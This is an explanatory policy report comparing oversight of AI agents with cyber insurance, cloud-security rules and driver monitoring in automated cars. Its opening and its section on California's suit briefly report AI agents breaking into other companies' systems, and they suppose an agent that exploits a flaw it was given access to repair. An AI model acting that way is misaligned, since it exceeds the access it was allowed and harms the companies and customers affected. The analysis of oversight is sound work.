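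On 15 July, before AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, Rosanes (2026) warned in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that conventional insurance policies weren't built for agents. By late August, MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

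Most cyber policies are written for losses caused by a particular kind of security event, such as a criminal breaking into a server. An agent can cause a loss without such an event. For example, a company might give an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent might exploit a flaw and expose customers' data. There is no outside attacker in this case, and the company authorised the agent's access. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out the same gap in NIST's definition of a security incident, but in an insurance policy it determines whether the company gets paid.

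Insurers mostly clarified how existing wording applied to AI and did not add exclusions. QBE said its cyber policies still cover a conventional incident that AI helps cause. Some insurers were discussing narrower exclusions, one for losses that a single model causes at many companies at once and another for losses from an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision. The second could affect the shop owner, whose agent might pay a genuine but badly overpriced invoice without any security failure.

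The incidents seem to have changed how insurers define a covered event more than what supervision they demand. Claims Journal mentions no insurer that responded by requiring a person to approve an agent's actions. That makes sense, because the incidents happened during developers' tests, where approving each action would have been impractical.

### What a lower premium can achieve

An example with assumed numbers shows how much supervision an insurer can encourage through price alone. A firm uses an agent with a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The expected annual loss is 0.02 × $5 million = $100,000. The insurer charges 1.4 times that, or $140,000, to cover claims, costs and profit.

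A control that halves the chance of a loss would cut the premium by $70,000. If the control also slows the agent's work enough to cost the firm $120,000 a year, the firm won't adopt it for the discount. To make it worthwhile, the control would have to reduce the chance of a loss by a share *r* where

*r* × $140,000 > $120,000, that is, where *r* is more than about 86%.

An insurer that halved the premium for any firm with an approval prompt could easily be giving too large a discount. Suppose the chance of a loss falls in proportion to the share of harmful actions a reviewer stops. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, which would justify a discount of about $19,000. The people who reviewed every action in Yan's study blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones, which would justify about $83,000.

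A customer's contract can change the firm's decision. Suppose a bank will hire the firm only if it has insurance, and insurers will cover it only with the control. The lost speed from the control and the premium for the cheaper policy together cost $190,000 a year. Without them, the firm loses the bank's business and bears the expected loss of $100,000 itself. It should therefore adopt the control if the bank's business brings in more than $90,000 a year in profit.

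But this works only if no insurer will cover the firm without the control. If a rival insurer would cover the firm without it for $140,000, the firm can satisfy the bank, keep the agent fast and save $50,000. The bank's demand for insurance would then have no effect on oversight, unless the bank also demanded the control.

The premium also reflects only losses that the insurer expects to pay. Suppose the same event would do another $10 million of harm to people who could never win a lawsuit. The control would prevent an average of $150,000 of harm a year, which is more than its $120,000 cost, but the firm would still have no financial reason to adopt it. Applicants whom an agent unfairly rejects could be unable to win a lawsuit if they never find out why they were rejected.

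### Do insurers act as private regulators?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can act as regulators. Insurers pay for accidents, so they want fewer of them. They see claims from many customers, so they can learn which precautions work, often better than a government agency can. They can then use prices, conditions and inspections to make customers take those precautions. Competition should push them to do this well, because an insurer that judges risk accurately can offer careful customers a better price.

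Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have less ability and incentive to reduce risk than this suggests. An insurer can protect itself by charging more or excluding a loss, without making anyone safer. Studying precautions is expensive, and rivals can copy the results for free. Strict conditions can also drive customers to an insurer that asks fewer questions, as in the example of the bank's supplier.

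Cyber insurance gives some support to both sides. Ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, and insurers began refusing to cover many companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication. No law made most of those companies adopt it, so insurers acted somewhat like regulators. But they had sold cyber insurance for about two decades by then, and they acted only after heavy losses. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues studied policies filed with American state regulators for *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019) and found that some insurers charged flat rates and paid little attention to a customer's security.

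Insurers' results improved after they became stricter, but higher prices could also explain the improvement. American cyber claims fell from roughly 70% of premiums in 2020 to less than half in 2022. Marsh found that American cyber insurance prices had more than doubled in the year to late 2021. If an insurer doubles its prices and pays the same claims, its claims fall from 70% of premiums to 35%, even if it prevents no attacks. Attacks also continued, and ransomware victims around the world paid more than $1 billion in 2023, a record at the time, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis.

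Better evidence comes from comparing companies with and without the control. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, found that organisations that used multi-factor authentication widely were only about 29% less likely to suffer a successful attack (a factor of 1.4). Even that may overstate the benefit, because these organisations probably take other precautions. A Microsoft study of individual accounts found a reduction in risk of more than 99%. Both results can be right, because an attacker who can't get into a protected account may find another way into the company.

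Insurers can therefore spread a control that is cheap, well understood and easy to check, and it may do some good even if it prevents fewer losses than they hoped. Spending caps and restricted accounts fit that description much better than human approval. Agents may also not have an equivalent of multi-factor authentication yet. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company plans to sell insurers evidence about AI risk, which is a commercial reason to emphasise the problem, but ordinary login security clearly wouldn't stop an agent from misusing access that its owner gave it.

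Insurers also lack the claims data that Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument depends on. They have years of records on ransomware and can study the claims record of Waymo's driverless cars, but they have relatively little data on losses caused by agents. They can't rely on developers' knowledge instead, because the AI industry is still discovering how autonomous models work and which security controls can contain them, as Romanosky said in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Claims data is also less useful when models change often, since last year's claims may be a poor guide to losses from this year's agent.

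### When one model fails everywhere

Even good data wouldn't solve the problem of many companies relying on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like the one in the premium example and collects $140 million a year. If their losses are independent, it should expect about 20 a year, costing $100 million in total, and more than 30 in only about one year in a hundred.

Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use one model, which has a 2% chance each year of a fault that causes a loss at every firm. The average yearly loss is still $100 million, but when the fault occurs, the insurer owes $5 billion, or almost 36 years of premiums. Even if the fault hit only a tenth of the firms, the insurer would owe more than three years of premiums. An insurer might therefore refuse to cover a shared failure even if it knew the exact risk. Customers have reason to worry about such a refusal because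 so many of them are exposed. *Viewpoint*, an opinion piece about cyber insurers' "blind spot" (Phillips, 2026), cites a McKinsey finding that 88% of organisations regularly use AI.

Correlated losses also affect which kind of oversight an insurer should prefer. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, but an attack that gets past the check could work on every customer who relies on it. Human reviewers at 1,000 firms are less likely to all make the same mistake on the same day, but they would give an insurer only modest protection if each one missed most dangerous actions. A spending cap set separately by each firm would be more useful, because it limits the loss even if the model and its automated check both fail.

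### California's suit and who bears the loss

If a fault in a model causes losses at many companies, their insurers may pay first and then try to recover the money from the developer. They could recover it only if the developer were legally responsible. California's suit against OpenAI could help settle when a developer is responsible. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

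In August, Claims Journal wrote that the summer's incidents had caused no reported damage. But suppose the break-in had cost Hugging Face $5 million. If Hugging Face had cyber insurance, its insurer would probably have paid most of that, because an outside agent had entered its systems without permission. The insurer could then have sued OpenAI. If a court held OpenAI responsible, OpenAI or its insurer would pay. Otherwise, Hugging Face's insurer would bear the loss.

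California's suit won't settle all of this, because a state's claim for penalties differs from a victim's claim for damages. California law also bars insurers from paying fines, penalties or restitution in cases the attorney general brings under the state's unfair competition or false advertising laws. OpenAI would have to pay any penalties under those laws itself, which would give it a direct reason to improve its safeguards, whatever its insurers thought.

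The largest developers may not depend much on insurers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources said the amount was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. A developer that pays its own losses still wants to avoid them, but no insurer can impose oversight conditions on it.

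A ruling that the attack was foreseeable would also help insurers judge developers, especially if it identified which safeguards were missing, but it would help the shop owner much less. AI companies' standard terms usually limit what a business customer can recover, often to roughly what it paid for the service over the past year. If the owner pays $240 a year for an agent that sends $40,000 to a fraudster, most of the loss will probably stay with the shop or its insurer. The insurer would then have more reason to require the owner to cap the agent's spending than to pursue the developer.

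## What cloud security shows

Companies argued over how to divide responsibility between technology providers and their customers long before they had AI agents. Cloud computing, in which customers rent storage and computing power over the internet, became a large business in the late 2000s. Standards bodies and government buyers built on the vendors' descriptions of their own duties, and serious breaches later exposed gaps in this division of responsibility.

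### Who secures what

Under the *shared responsibility model*, the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer secures its own settings. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* is a well-known version. AWS looks after everything from the buildings up to the software that divides one machine among many customers. The customer looks after the operating system it installs, its applications and its firewall settings. If the shop owner keeps invoices in AWS storage, AWS has to keep intruders out of the data centre, but the owner decides who can open the files.

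The division depends on what the customer rents. *Cloud Security* (2024), from GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains the main types of service. A customer that rents only basic infrastructure supplies its own operating system and applications. If it rents finished software, such as an email service, the provider runs almost everything and the customer mostly manages accounts, passwords and permissions.

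Other organisations built on the same idea. CIS, a non-profit that publishes recommended security settings, based its advice to AWS customers on AWS's division of duties. The Cloud Security Alliance published a list of cloud security controls in 2010 and opened its public registry of providers a year later. Version 4 of the list has 197 controls, and providers can state for each one whether they, the customer or both must carry it out. At the registry's lowest level, providers answer a questionnaire about themselves, while higher levels require an outside audit.

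Many business customers also ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a provider's controls. The report always covers security, and the provider can add other subjects, such as privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report assesses how they worked over several months. Providers choose their own controls to meet the common criteria, so two companies with SOC 2 reports may have quite different controls. The report also lists controls that customers have to operate themselves. ISO/IEC 27017, an international standard from 2015, contains separate advice for providers and customers, and calls for them to document which of them is responsible for each task.

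AWS probably deserves only part of the credit for this shared vocabulary. A customer can't patch a machine it has no access to, so any sensible division of responsibility would look similar, and NIST's 2011 definitions of cloud services implied much the same division. But the model suits vendors because, under it, a badly chosen permission counts as the customer's failure, while the vendor remains free to choose the default setting.

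### FedRAMP

The US government requires this kind of paperwork before a federal agency can use a cloud service. The White House's budget office created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011, and the General Services Administration runs it. Each agency used to vet cloud services separately, but FedRAMP lets many agencies rely on one review.

On the traditional route, a provider writes a security plan and hires an accredited assessor to test its controls. An agency that wants the service reviews the results and authorises it. FedRAMP then checks the file and lists the service so that other agencies can reuse the work. By April 2023, FedRAMP had authorised 300 services. The 24 largest agencies had 1,478 authorisations to use them, up 60% from July 2019, or about five per service.

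The number of controls a provider needs depends on the *impact level*, which is how much harm a security failure could do.

| Impact level | Possible harm to an agency or the public | Share of agencies' authorisations, April 2023 | Closest class since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | 7% | B |
| Moderate | Serious | 76% | C |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | 17% | D |

A calendar of public events would probably be low impact, while systems for police, emergency services or hospitals are often high.

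Eight providers gave GAO estimates of their authorisation costs, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. Part of the difference comes from what they counted. One estimate of about $367,000 covered only the outside assessor, while a small business that included staff, contractors and system upgrades reported $3 million. Secureframe puts the typical wait for authorisation at more than 18 months. It sells help with compliance, so it benefits if the process looks difficult, but GAO also found that agencies and providers struggled to get timely answers.

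Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022, eleven years after the budget office set it up. The budget office replaced its original policy in July 2024, and GSA announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. Providers using 20x show their security through measurable evidence, much of it automated, instead of long written descriptions. In the pilots, FedRAMP initially authorised 12 of 26 submissions at the low level and 8 of 14 at the moderate level. Secureframe reports that some took as little as three months.

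The new route opened to providers generally in August 2026. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes the new rules mandatory for everyone from 1 January 2027 and ends new applications under the old system on 11 June 2027. FedRAMP now calls its approvals certifications. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported that Perplexity was the first company to get a certification through the full new process at Class C, the class closest to moderate.

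Agencies have never followed the requirement completely. Nine told the budget office in early fiscal 2023 that they were using unauthorised services. Edwards (2026) reports in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* that the Department of Veterans Affairs doesn't require vendors to be certified before they win a contract, although they may still need certification before they handle the department's data.

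### Amazon closes the buckets

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called *buckets*. Buckets have always been private by default, but customers sometimes made them public by mistake. In 2017 the security firm UpGuard found personal details of about 198 million American voters in a bucket that Deep Root Analytics, a Republican data firm, had left open to the public.

In 2018 Amazon added Block Public Access, a setting that overrides such mistakes. If an employee tries to make a bucket public while the block is on, AWS rejects the change. Amazon turned the setting on for buckets that customers created through its website, but not for those that many companies create with their own software. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) promised the block for every new bucket, and AWS (2023) confirmed on 28 April that the change had reached all regions.

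Security researchers and journalists probably supplied most of the pressure by publicising one leak after another. In AWS's *Heads-Up*, Jeff Barr presented the change as long-recommended practice and didn't mention leaks, so this is an inference from the timing. Barr also thought that most applications didn't need public buckets, so the new default required little change from most customers. Even so, AWS took more than four years to turn the block on public access from an option into the default for all new buckets. It left existing buckets as they were, and customers can still remove the block.

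### Microsoft stops charging for a log

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that the hackers had obtained a key Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the digital passes that let people into consumer email accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's software let them use the key to enter government accounts too. Under the shared responsibility model, Microsoft was responsible for both the key and the flaw, and customers could have done little to keep the hackers out.

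Yet a customer discovered the intrusion. The State Department had written its own alarm, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which searched a log of access to its mailboxes. It had that log only because it paid for a premium licence. The Commerce Department didn't have the licence. Microsoft turned on the log for Commerce after the intrusion, but the log recorded only new activity, so Commerce couldn't fully check for itself what the hackers had done. British victims had the same problem.

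The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had been pressing Microsoft to widen access to security logs before the intrusion. Security Magazine's *CISA and Microsoft partner to expand access to logging capabilities* (2023) reported that CISA's staff had spent several years identifying important logs that cost extra. CISA's director said that talks with Microsoft had lasted more than a year. Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on 11 July 2023 and promised wider access eight days later. Microsoft probably already had the idea, but the intrusion seems to have ended the delay.

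Microsoft said in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that customers with its standard audit service would get more than 30 types of log previously reserved for premium customers, and that it would keep their logs for 180 days instead of 90. CISA announced in February 2024 that all federal agencies using the audit service would get the expanded logs. Directions on Microsoft (2023) pointed out that Microsoft hadn't made logging free for all business customers.

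The Board's report came out in 2024, too late to have caused Microsoft's decision, but the Board called for more from the whole industry. It wanted every cloud provider to log all access to customers' business data, including the provider's own access, and to make those logs available for at least six months at no extra charge. It also wanted FedRAMP to require free logs. These measures would help victims notice an intrusion and measure the damage, but logs alone wouldn't have stopped the hackers.

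### Snowflake requires a second proof of identity

Snowflake stores and analyses data for large companies. In spring 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to enter its customers' accounts and took data that included call records of nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, helped notify about 165 organisations that might have been exposed. It found no sign that the criminals had broken into Snowflake's own systems. The accounts they entered didn't use multi-factor authentication, which Snowflake offered but didn't require.

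Snowflake changed its own product, even though it could have said that its customers had failed to do their part. From October 2024, it made multi-factor authentication the default for password sign-ins in new accounts, and it later promised to block password-only sign-ins by November 2025. Snowflake presented the second step as part of CISA's Secure by Design pledge, a voluntary set of promises by software companies. The thefts had also publicly embarrassed Snowflake and its customers, and insurers were already demanding multi-factor authentication.

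Snowflake then extended the deadline. In May 2025, it exempted sign-ins from outside tools, such as charting programs, until March 2026 (Snowflake, 2025). Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* puts the last stage between August and October 2026 and attributes the latest extension to customers who found the timetable too complex. Software that signs in automatically can't type a code from a phone, so customers had to move it to another sign-in method. Trial accounts and "reader" accounts are exempt. Two years after the thefts, Snowflake was still phasing in a control that customers could have turned on before the thefts happened.

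### Was the paperwork strict and the protection late?

The dates mostly support the view that cloud security had compliance paperwork years before it had protective defaults. FedRAMP, SOC 2 and the Cloud Security Alliance's registry all existed by about 2011. The three protections became or began to become standard between 2023 and 2026, after harm that the paperwork hadn't prevented.

Commercial incentives probably explain much of the order. A common audit saves money for buyers, who would otherwise each investigate the same provider, and for providers, who would otherwise answer the same questions many times. Protective defaults usually cost somebody money or cause trouble. Amazon risked breaking some customers' software, Snowflake made its customers rebuild automated sign-ins, and Microsoft gave away something it had been selling. A public breach can make it more expensive for the vendor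 to keep its existing defaults.

But the paperwork was less strict than it looked. A ProPublica investigation published in March 2026 describes FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data. From 2020, reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. They spent 480 hours on the review without getting the detail they wanted and ended it in October 2023. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams.

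A new team restarted the review in 2024 and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the service that December anyway, with conditions and a warning to agencies, largely because agencies already depended on it. The rules had let them use it during the review, so each year of delay made a refusal more disruptive. The assessors were also in a weak position because Microsoft hired and paid them. A former reviewer said two of them had privately told FedRAMP they couldn't get the information they needed. One of the firms, Kratos, disputes this and stands by its assessment.

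FedRAMP may now have even less capacity for difficult reviews. It authorised 144 services in the 2025 fiscal year. At 480 hours each, the reviews would have required 33 people working full time, but ProPublica put FedRAMP's remaining staff at roughly two dozen. Most services are simpler than GCC High, and automation should help. Still, GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. That is looser than the budget office's 2024 policy, which called for rigorous reviews.

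Strict security requirements and audits can also miss the control that matters. The Board found that the government's existing requirements didn't consistently include sound handling of signing keys, which was central to the 2023 intrusion. A SOC 2 report on Snowflake could have been completely accurate without preventing the 2024 thefts, because the auditor examines Snowflake's controls, not whether each customer has turned on multi-factor authentication.

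Not every protective default came late or after a scandal. Amazon's storage buckets were private from the start, and in 2019 Microsoft began turning on basic protections, including multi-factor authentication, for new business customers of its identity service. In all three cases here, the vendor eventually made its default stricter or its protection free, so the cases can't show how often vendors change nothing after a breach.

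The stricter position therefore prevailed early in deciding what providers had to document. The looser position on customers' settings lasted for years, until vendors set stricter defaults that customers could sometimes still turn off. FedRAMP's redesign is now reducing the written documentation it requires, although automated evidence could make the remaining checks more reliable if it shows how a system works today rather than at the last audit.

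### Do certified providers suffer fewer breaches?

The evidence from these programmes isn't good enough to tell whether they improved security. In 2019, almost half of 24 federal agencies told GAO that FedRAMP had improved the security of their data. The agencies knew their own systems, but they were giving an opinion and hadn't based it on a comparison of breach rates.

Individual breaches don't settle the question either. The version of Microsoft's government cloud that hackers entered in 2023 had FedRAMP authorisation, so authorisation doesn't guarantee safety. But government email attracts unusually capable attackers, and the service might have done worse without the review.

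A good study would compare similar providers holding similar data and allow for breaches that nobody notices. Suppose 300 certified providers report 6 breaches in a year, a rate of 2%, while 1,000 uncertified ones report 10, a rate of 1%. If the certified providers keep better logs and notice 80% of their breaches, while the others notice only 20%, the true rates are 2.5% and 5%. The certified providers then have half the true breach rate, even though their reported rate is twice as high. With different assumptions, they could just as easily have the higher true rate. The evidence is better for some individual controls, such as multi-factor authentication, than for certificates that cover hundreds of controls.

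### Where agents are different

Unlike an agent, a cloud service doesn't choose its own actions, so Amazon could remove most of the danger of buckets being made public with one fixed rule and know in advance what the rule would block. Some limits on agents work the same way, such as a spending cap or an account without permission to delete. But an agent can also do harm without breaking any limit, as when the shop's agent pays the same invoice twice.

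The shared responsibility model doesn't clearly assign responsibility for that mistake. When a storage bucket leaks data, an investigator can usually trace the problem to the provider's infrastructure or the customer's settings. In the double payment case, the infrastructure worked and the owner's settings were reasonable. One company trained the model, another may have built the product around it, and the owner wrote a short instruction that didn't mention duplicates. All three influenced the agent's choice, and dividing responsibility between them is much harder than deciding who patches a server.

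Multi-factor authentication is also a poor model for approval prompts. Users have to prove who they are, usually once per session, and an honest user knows the right answer. An agent may ask them dozens of times a day whether an action is wise. Even sign-in requests can wear people down. In 2022 an attacker got into Uber's systems by sending a contractor sign-in requests until the contractor accepted one.

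None of the three cloud protections needs a person to judge every action, which probably made it easier for vendors to turn them on for everyone. They are therefore better precedents for spending caps, restricted accounts and free logs than for per-action approval, which coding agents' defaults have been moving away from. Cloud logs are a fairly good model for agent logs, but agent logs have to record more. The State Department needed to know who had opened which mailbox. A customer investigating an agent also needs to see the instructions and documents that led to an action, and how separate steps combined to cause harm.

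FedRAMP's experience with GCC High carries over more directly, because it depends on buyers' behaviour rather than the technology. An agency that has rebuilt its work around an agent will find it hard to give the agent up, even if a later review goes badly. AI products are already moving through the programme. FedRAMP (2026) records that it added ChatGPT to its list of priority AI services in September 2025, and Perplexity now has a FedRAMP Class C certificate. The certificate is evidence of how well Perplexity protects an agency's data, but an agency that lets Perplexity's agents send email or change records still has to decide which of those actions a person should approve.

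## What automated driving shows

An automated car, like an AI agent, chooses its actions whether or not a person is watching. Carmakers and regulators have argued for more than a decade over whether someone has to watch, and have settled on different answers for cars that assist a driver and cars that replace one.

### Who has to watch the road

The usual vocabulary for automated driving comes from SAE International, an engineering association whose committees include many carmaker employees. SAE published its six levels of driving automation in 2014. An SAE committee worked with a working group from ISO, the international standards body, on the current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

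| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who takes over when it can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or briefly intervenes | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Drives, under set conditions | System | A person, when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives, under set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | System | System |

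The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A driver who reads a text message at Level 2 has stopped supervising the car, which is their job even when it is steering perfectly. At Level 3 the driver may read the message but has to take over when the car signals.

A system's level describes the job the manufacturer gives it, not how well it drives. A Level 2 car could cross a continent without a mistake and still be Level 2, because its manufacturer leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. Manufacturers therefore have some choice over the level. Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that its city-driving software was Level 2, which kept the software outside the state's permit rules for autonomous vehicles.

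SAE International says its levels of driving automation don't "impose requirements" on driving systems, but regulators use them anyway. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, uses SAE's definitions in formal demands to carmakers, such as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

### Three positions on the watching driver

Around 2012, Google let employees use cars that could drive themselves on highways, provided they kept watching. Cameras recorded people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 miles per hour, as John Krafcik, then head of Google's sister company Waymo, told reporters in 2017. Google dropped the idea and worked on cars that would need no driver. Its reasoning, that people watch less as the car drives better, fits the research on people who supervise agents. But Google had no car business to protect,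 so it could wait more easily than a carmaker could.

Tesla released driving software widely and required drivers to supervise it. In 2015 it introduced Autopilot, which steers and controls speed on highways. From November 2022, any North American owner who paid for the more ambitious "Full Self-Driving" software could use the test version, and Tesla later added "(Supervised)" to the name. Tesla argues that an attentive driver is safer with the software than without it, and publishes figures showing more miles between crashes with Autopilot on. Those figures don't prove this, because people mostly used Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile, and Teslas are newer than most cars.

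Mercedes-Benz tried a narrow form of Level 3. German authorities approved its Drive Pilot in December 2021 for dense motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, a limit later raised to 95 km/h. The driver could watch a film but had about ten seconds to respond to an alert to take over. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. Mercedes turned to a Level 2 system for city streets. Buyers probably saw little reason to pay extra to look away in traffic jams when a supervised system worked on far more roads.

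### How driver monitoring entered rules and ratings

A car can check a driver's attention in two main ways. A sensor in the steering column can detect a hand on the wheel but not where the driver is looking, and some owners have bypassed it with a weight. A camera can track the driver's head and eyes, but the driver can cover the lens.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle regulations that Europe, Japan and many other countries apply. The United States doesn't apply them and lets carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 systems such as Drive Pilot. The car must keep checking that the driver is available, for example by detecting blinks and deliberate movements, and must stop by itself if the driver ignores a request to take over. The regulation originally limited these systems to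 60 km/h and has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 and took effect on 22 September 2024. The car must monitor the driver's hands and gaze, and warn a driver who looks away for about five seconds, in which time a car at 110 km/h travels more than 150 metres.

UNECE has already amended the regulation once, effective 26 September 2025, according to its consolidated text, *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). The regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs reports that a second set of amendments would improve driver monitoring but also extend what cars may do while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Norway's representative worried that this would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, but the working group sent the draft forward for a vote in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs also describes a related proposal that would let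 cars stop prompting drivers to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h.

Since July 2026, the European Union has also required a distraction warning in every new car sold, with or without automation. American federal law has no comparable rule, so the pressure on carmakers there comes mostly from ratings and recalls.

*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports tests of 14 partial automation systems by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. IIHS rated none of them "good", one "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor". It wanted a car to combine two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds of the driver losing focus, and to add a third kind or start slowing down before 20 seconds. Lexus's Teammate, the one acceptable system, began its alerts after four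 seconds and an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds.

Every part of the test had at least one system that did well, so the fixes were available. However, the ratings measured safeguards, not crashes, and the two Tesla systems ran software from before the company's December 2023 recall. IIHS still listed only the original 14 systems in January 2026, so the ratings can't show how much carmakers have improved.

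The European consumer programme Euro NCAP builds the case for supervision into its arithmetic. In its 2020 grading of highway assistance, a car got points for how well it assisted the driver, how well it kept the driver engaged and how well it handled emergencies. Only the lower of the first two scores counted:

total = min(assistance, engagement) + emergency backup.

Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 for assistance, 36 for engagement and 95 for backup. The total adds the backup score to the lower of the other two, so the car received 131 and a grade of "moderate". If its engagement score had matched its assistance score, it would have reached 182 and beaten the top car, a Mercedes with 174. Under this formula, a carmaker that improves the automation gains nothing unless it also keeps the driver involved. Euro NCAP's star ratings, which many more buyers notice, have given more weight to driver monitoring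 since the start of 2026.

### The Autopilot recall and its limits

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles, according to Fortune (2024). The agency examined 956 crashes and set aside 489 that were unrelated, had too little data or were another driver's fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into 211 frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften, 145 crashes in which cars left slippery roads, and 111 in which cars left the road after drivers accidentally switched off the automatic steering. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.

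NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's "weak driver engagement system" did too little to keep drivers watching, given what Autopilot allowed, and that this mismatch led to foreseeable misuse. The finding implies that if a company can foresee that drivers will stop watching, it has to address this in its design, because telling them to pay attention is not enough.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter controls, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. By January 2026 the update had reached 98.8% of the cars, based on figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

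Four months after the recall, NHTSA began investigating whether the update worked. It had found 20 later crashes of the same kinds, and NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that, with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's testers couldn't find any difference in when warnings began before and after the update. The 20 crashes alone don't prove the update failed, since nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how far people drove on Autopilot. The optional part is a clearer weakness, because the drivers most likely to turn it off are those it was meant to restrain. NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a result by early December 2026.

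In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, covering 3.2 million vehicles, after nine crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of them fatal, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In its July letter to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that the system's view was impaired or that they had to intervene. Monitoring a driver's eyes wouldn't solve that, because someone can look straight ahead and still not know what the car has failed to detect. NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into cars that ran red lights or drove the wrong way. At that point it had 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

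### Crash reports, marketing and federal law

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems at Level 2 or above. According to the electric-car news site Electrek, on 27 June 2024 Tesla reported a fatal crash that had happened in poor visibility seven months earlier, and the next day it began developing an update to detect poor visibility. The timing suggests that reporting can prompt repairs, though Tesla may already have planned the work.

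NHTSA loosened its reporting rules in June 2025. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a car needed towing, although they still have to report deaths, serious injuries and airbag deployments. They can also ask NHTSA to keep details confidential. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports that after a Tesla crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man, Tesla confirmed in its filing that driver assistance was on but withheld the details. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found similar gaps in November. Outsiders can therefore learn that the system was on, but not whether it warned the driver.

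In 2022 California's motor vehicle department accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge agreed and recommended a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. In December 2025 the department adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the department dropped the threatened suspension in February 2026. Tesla then went to court to overturn the finding. The case led to stricter wording in Tesla's marketing but didn't change how closely its cars monitor drivers.

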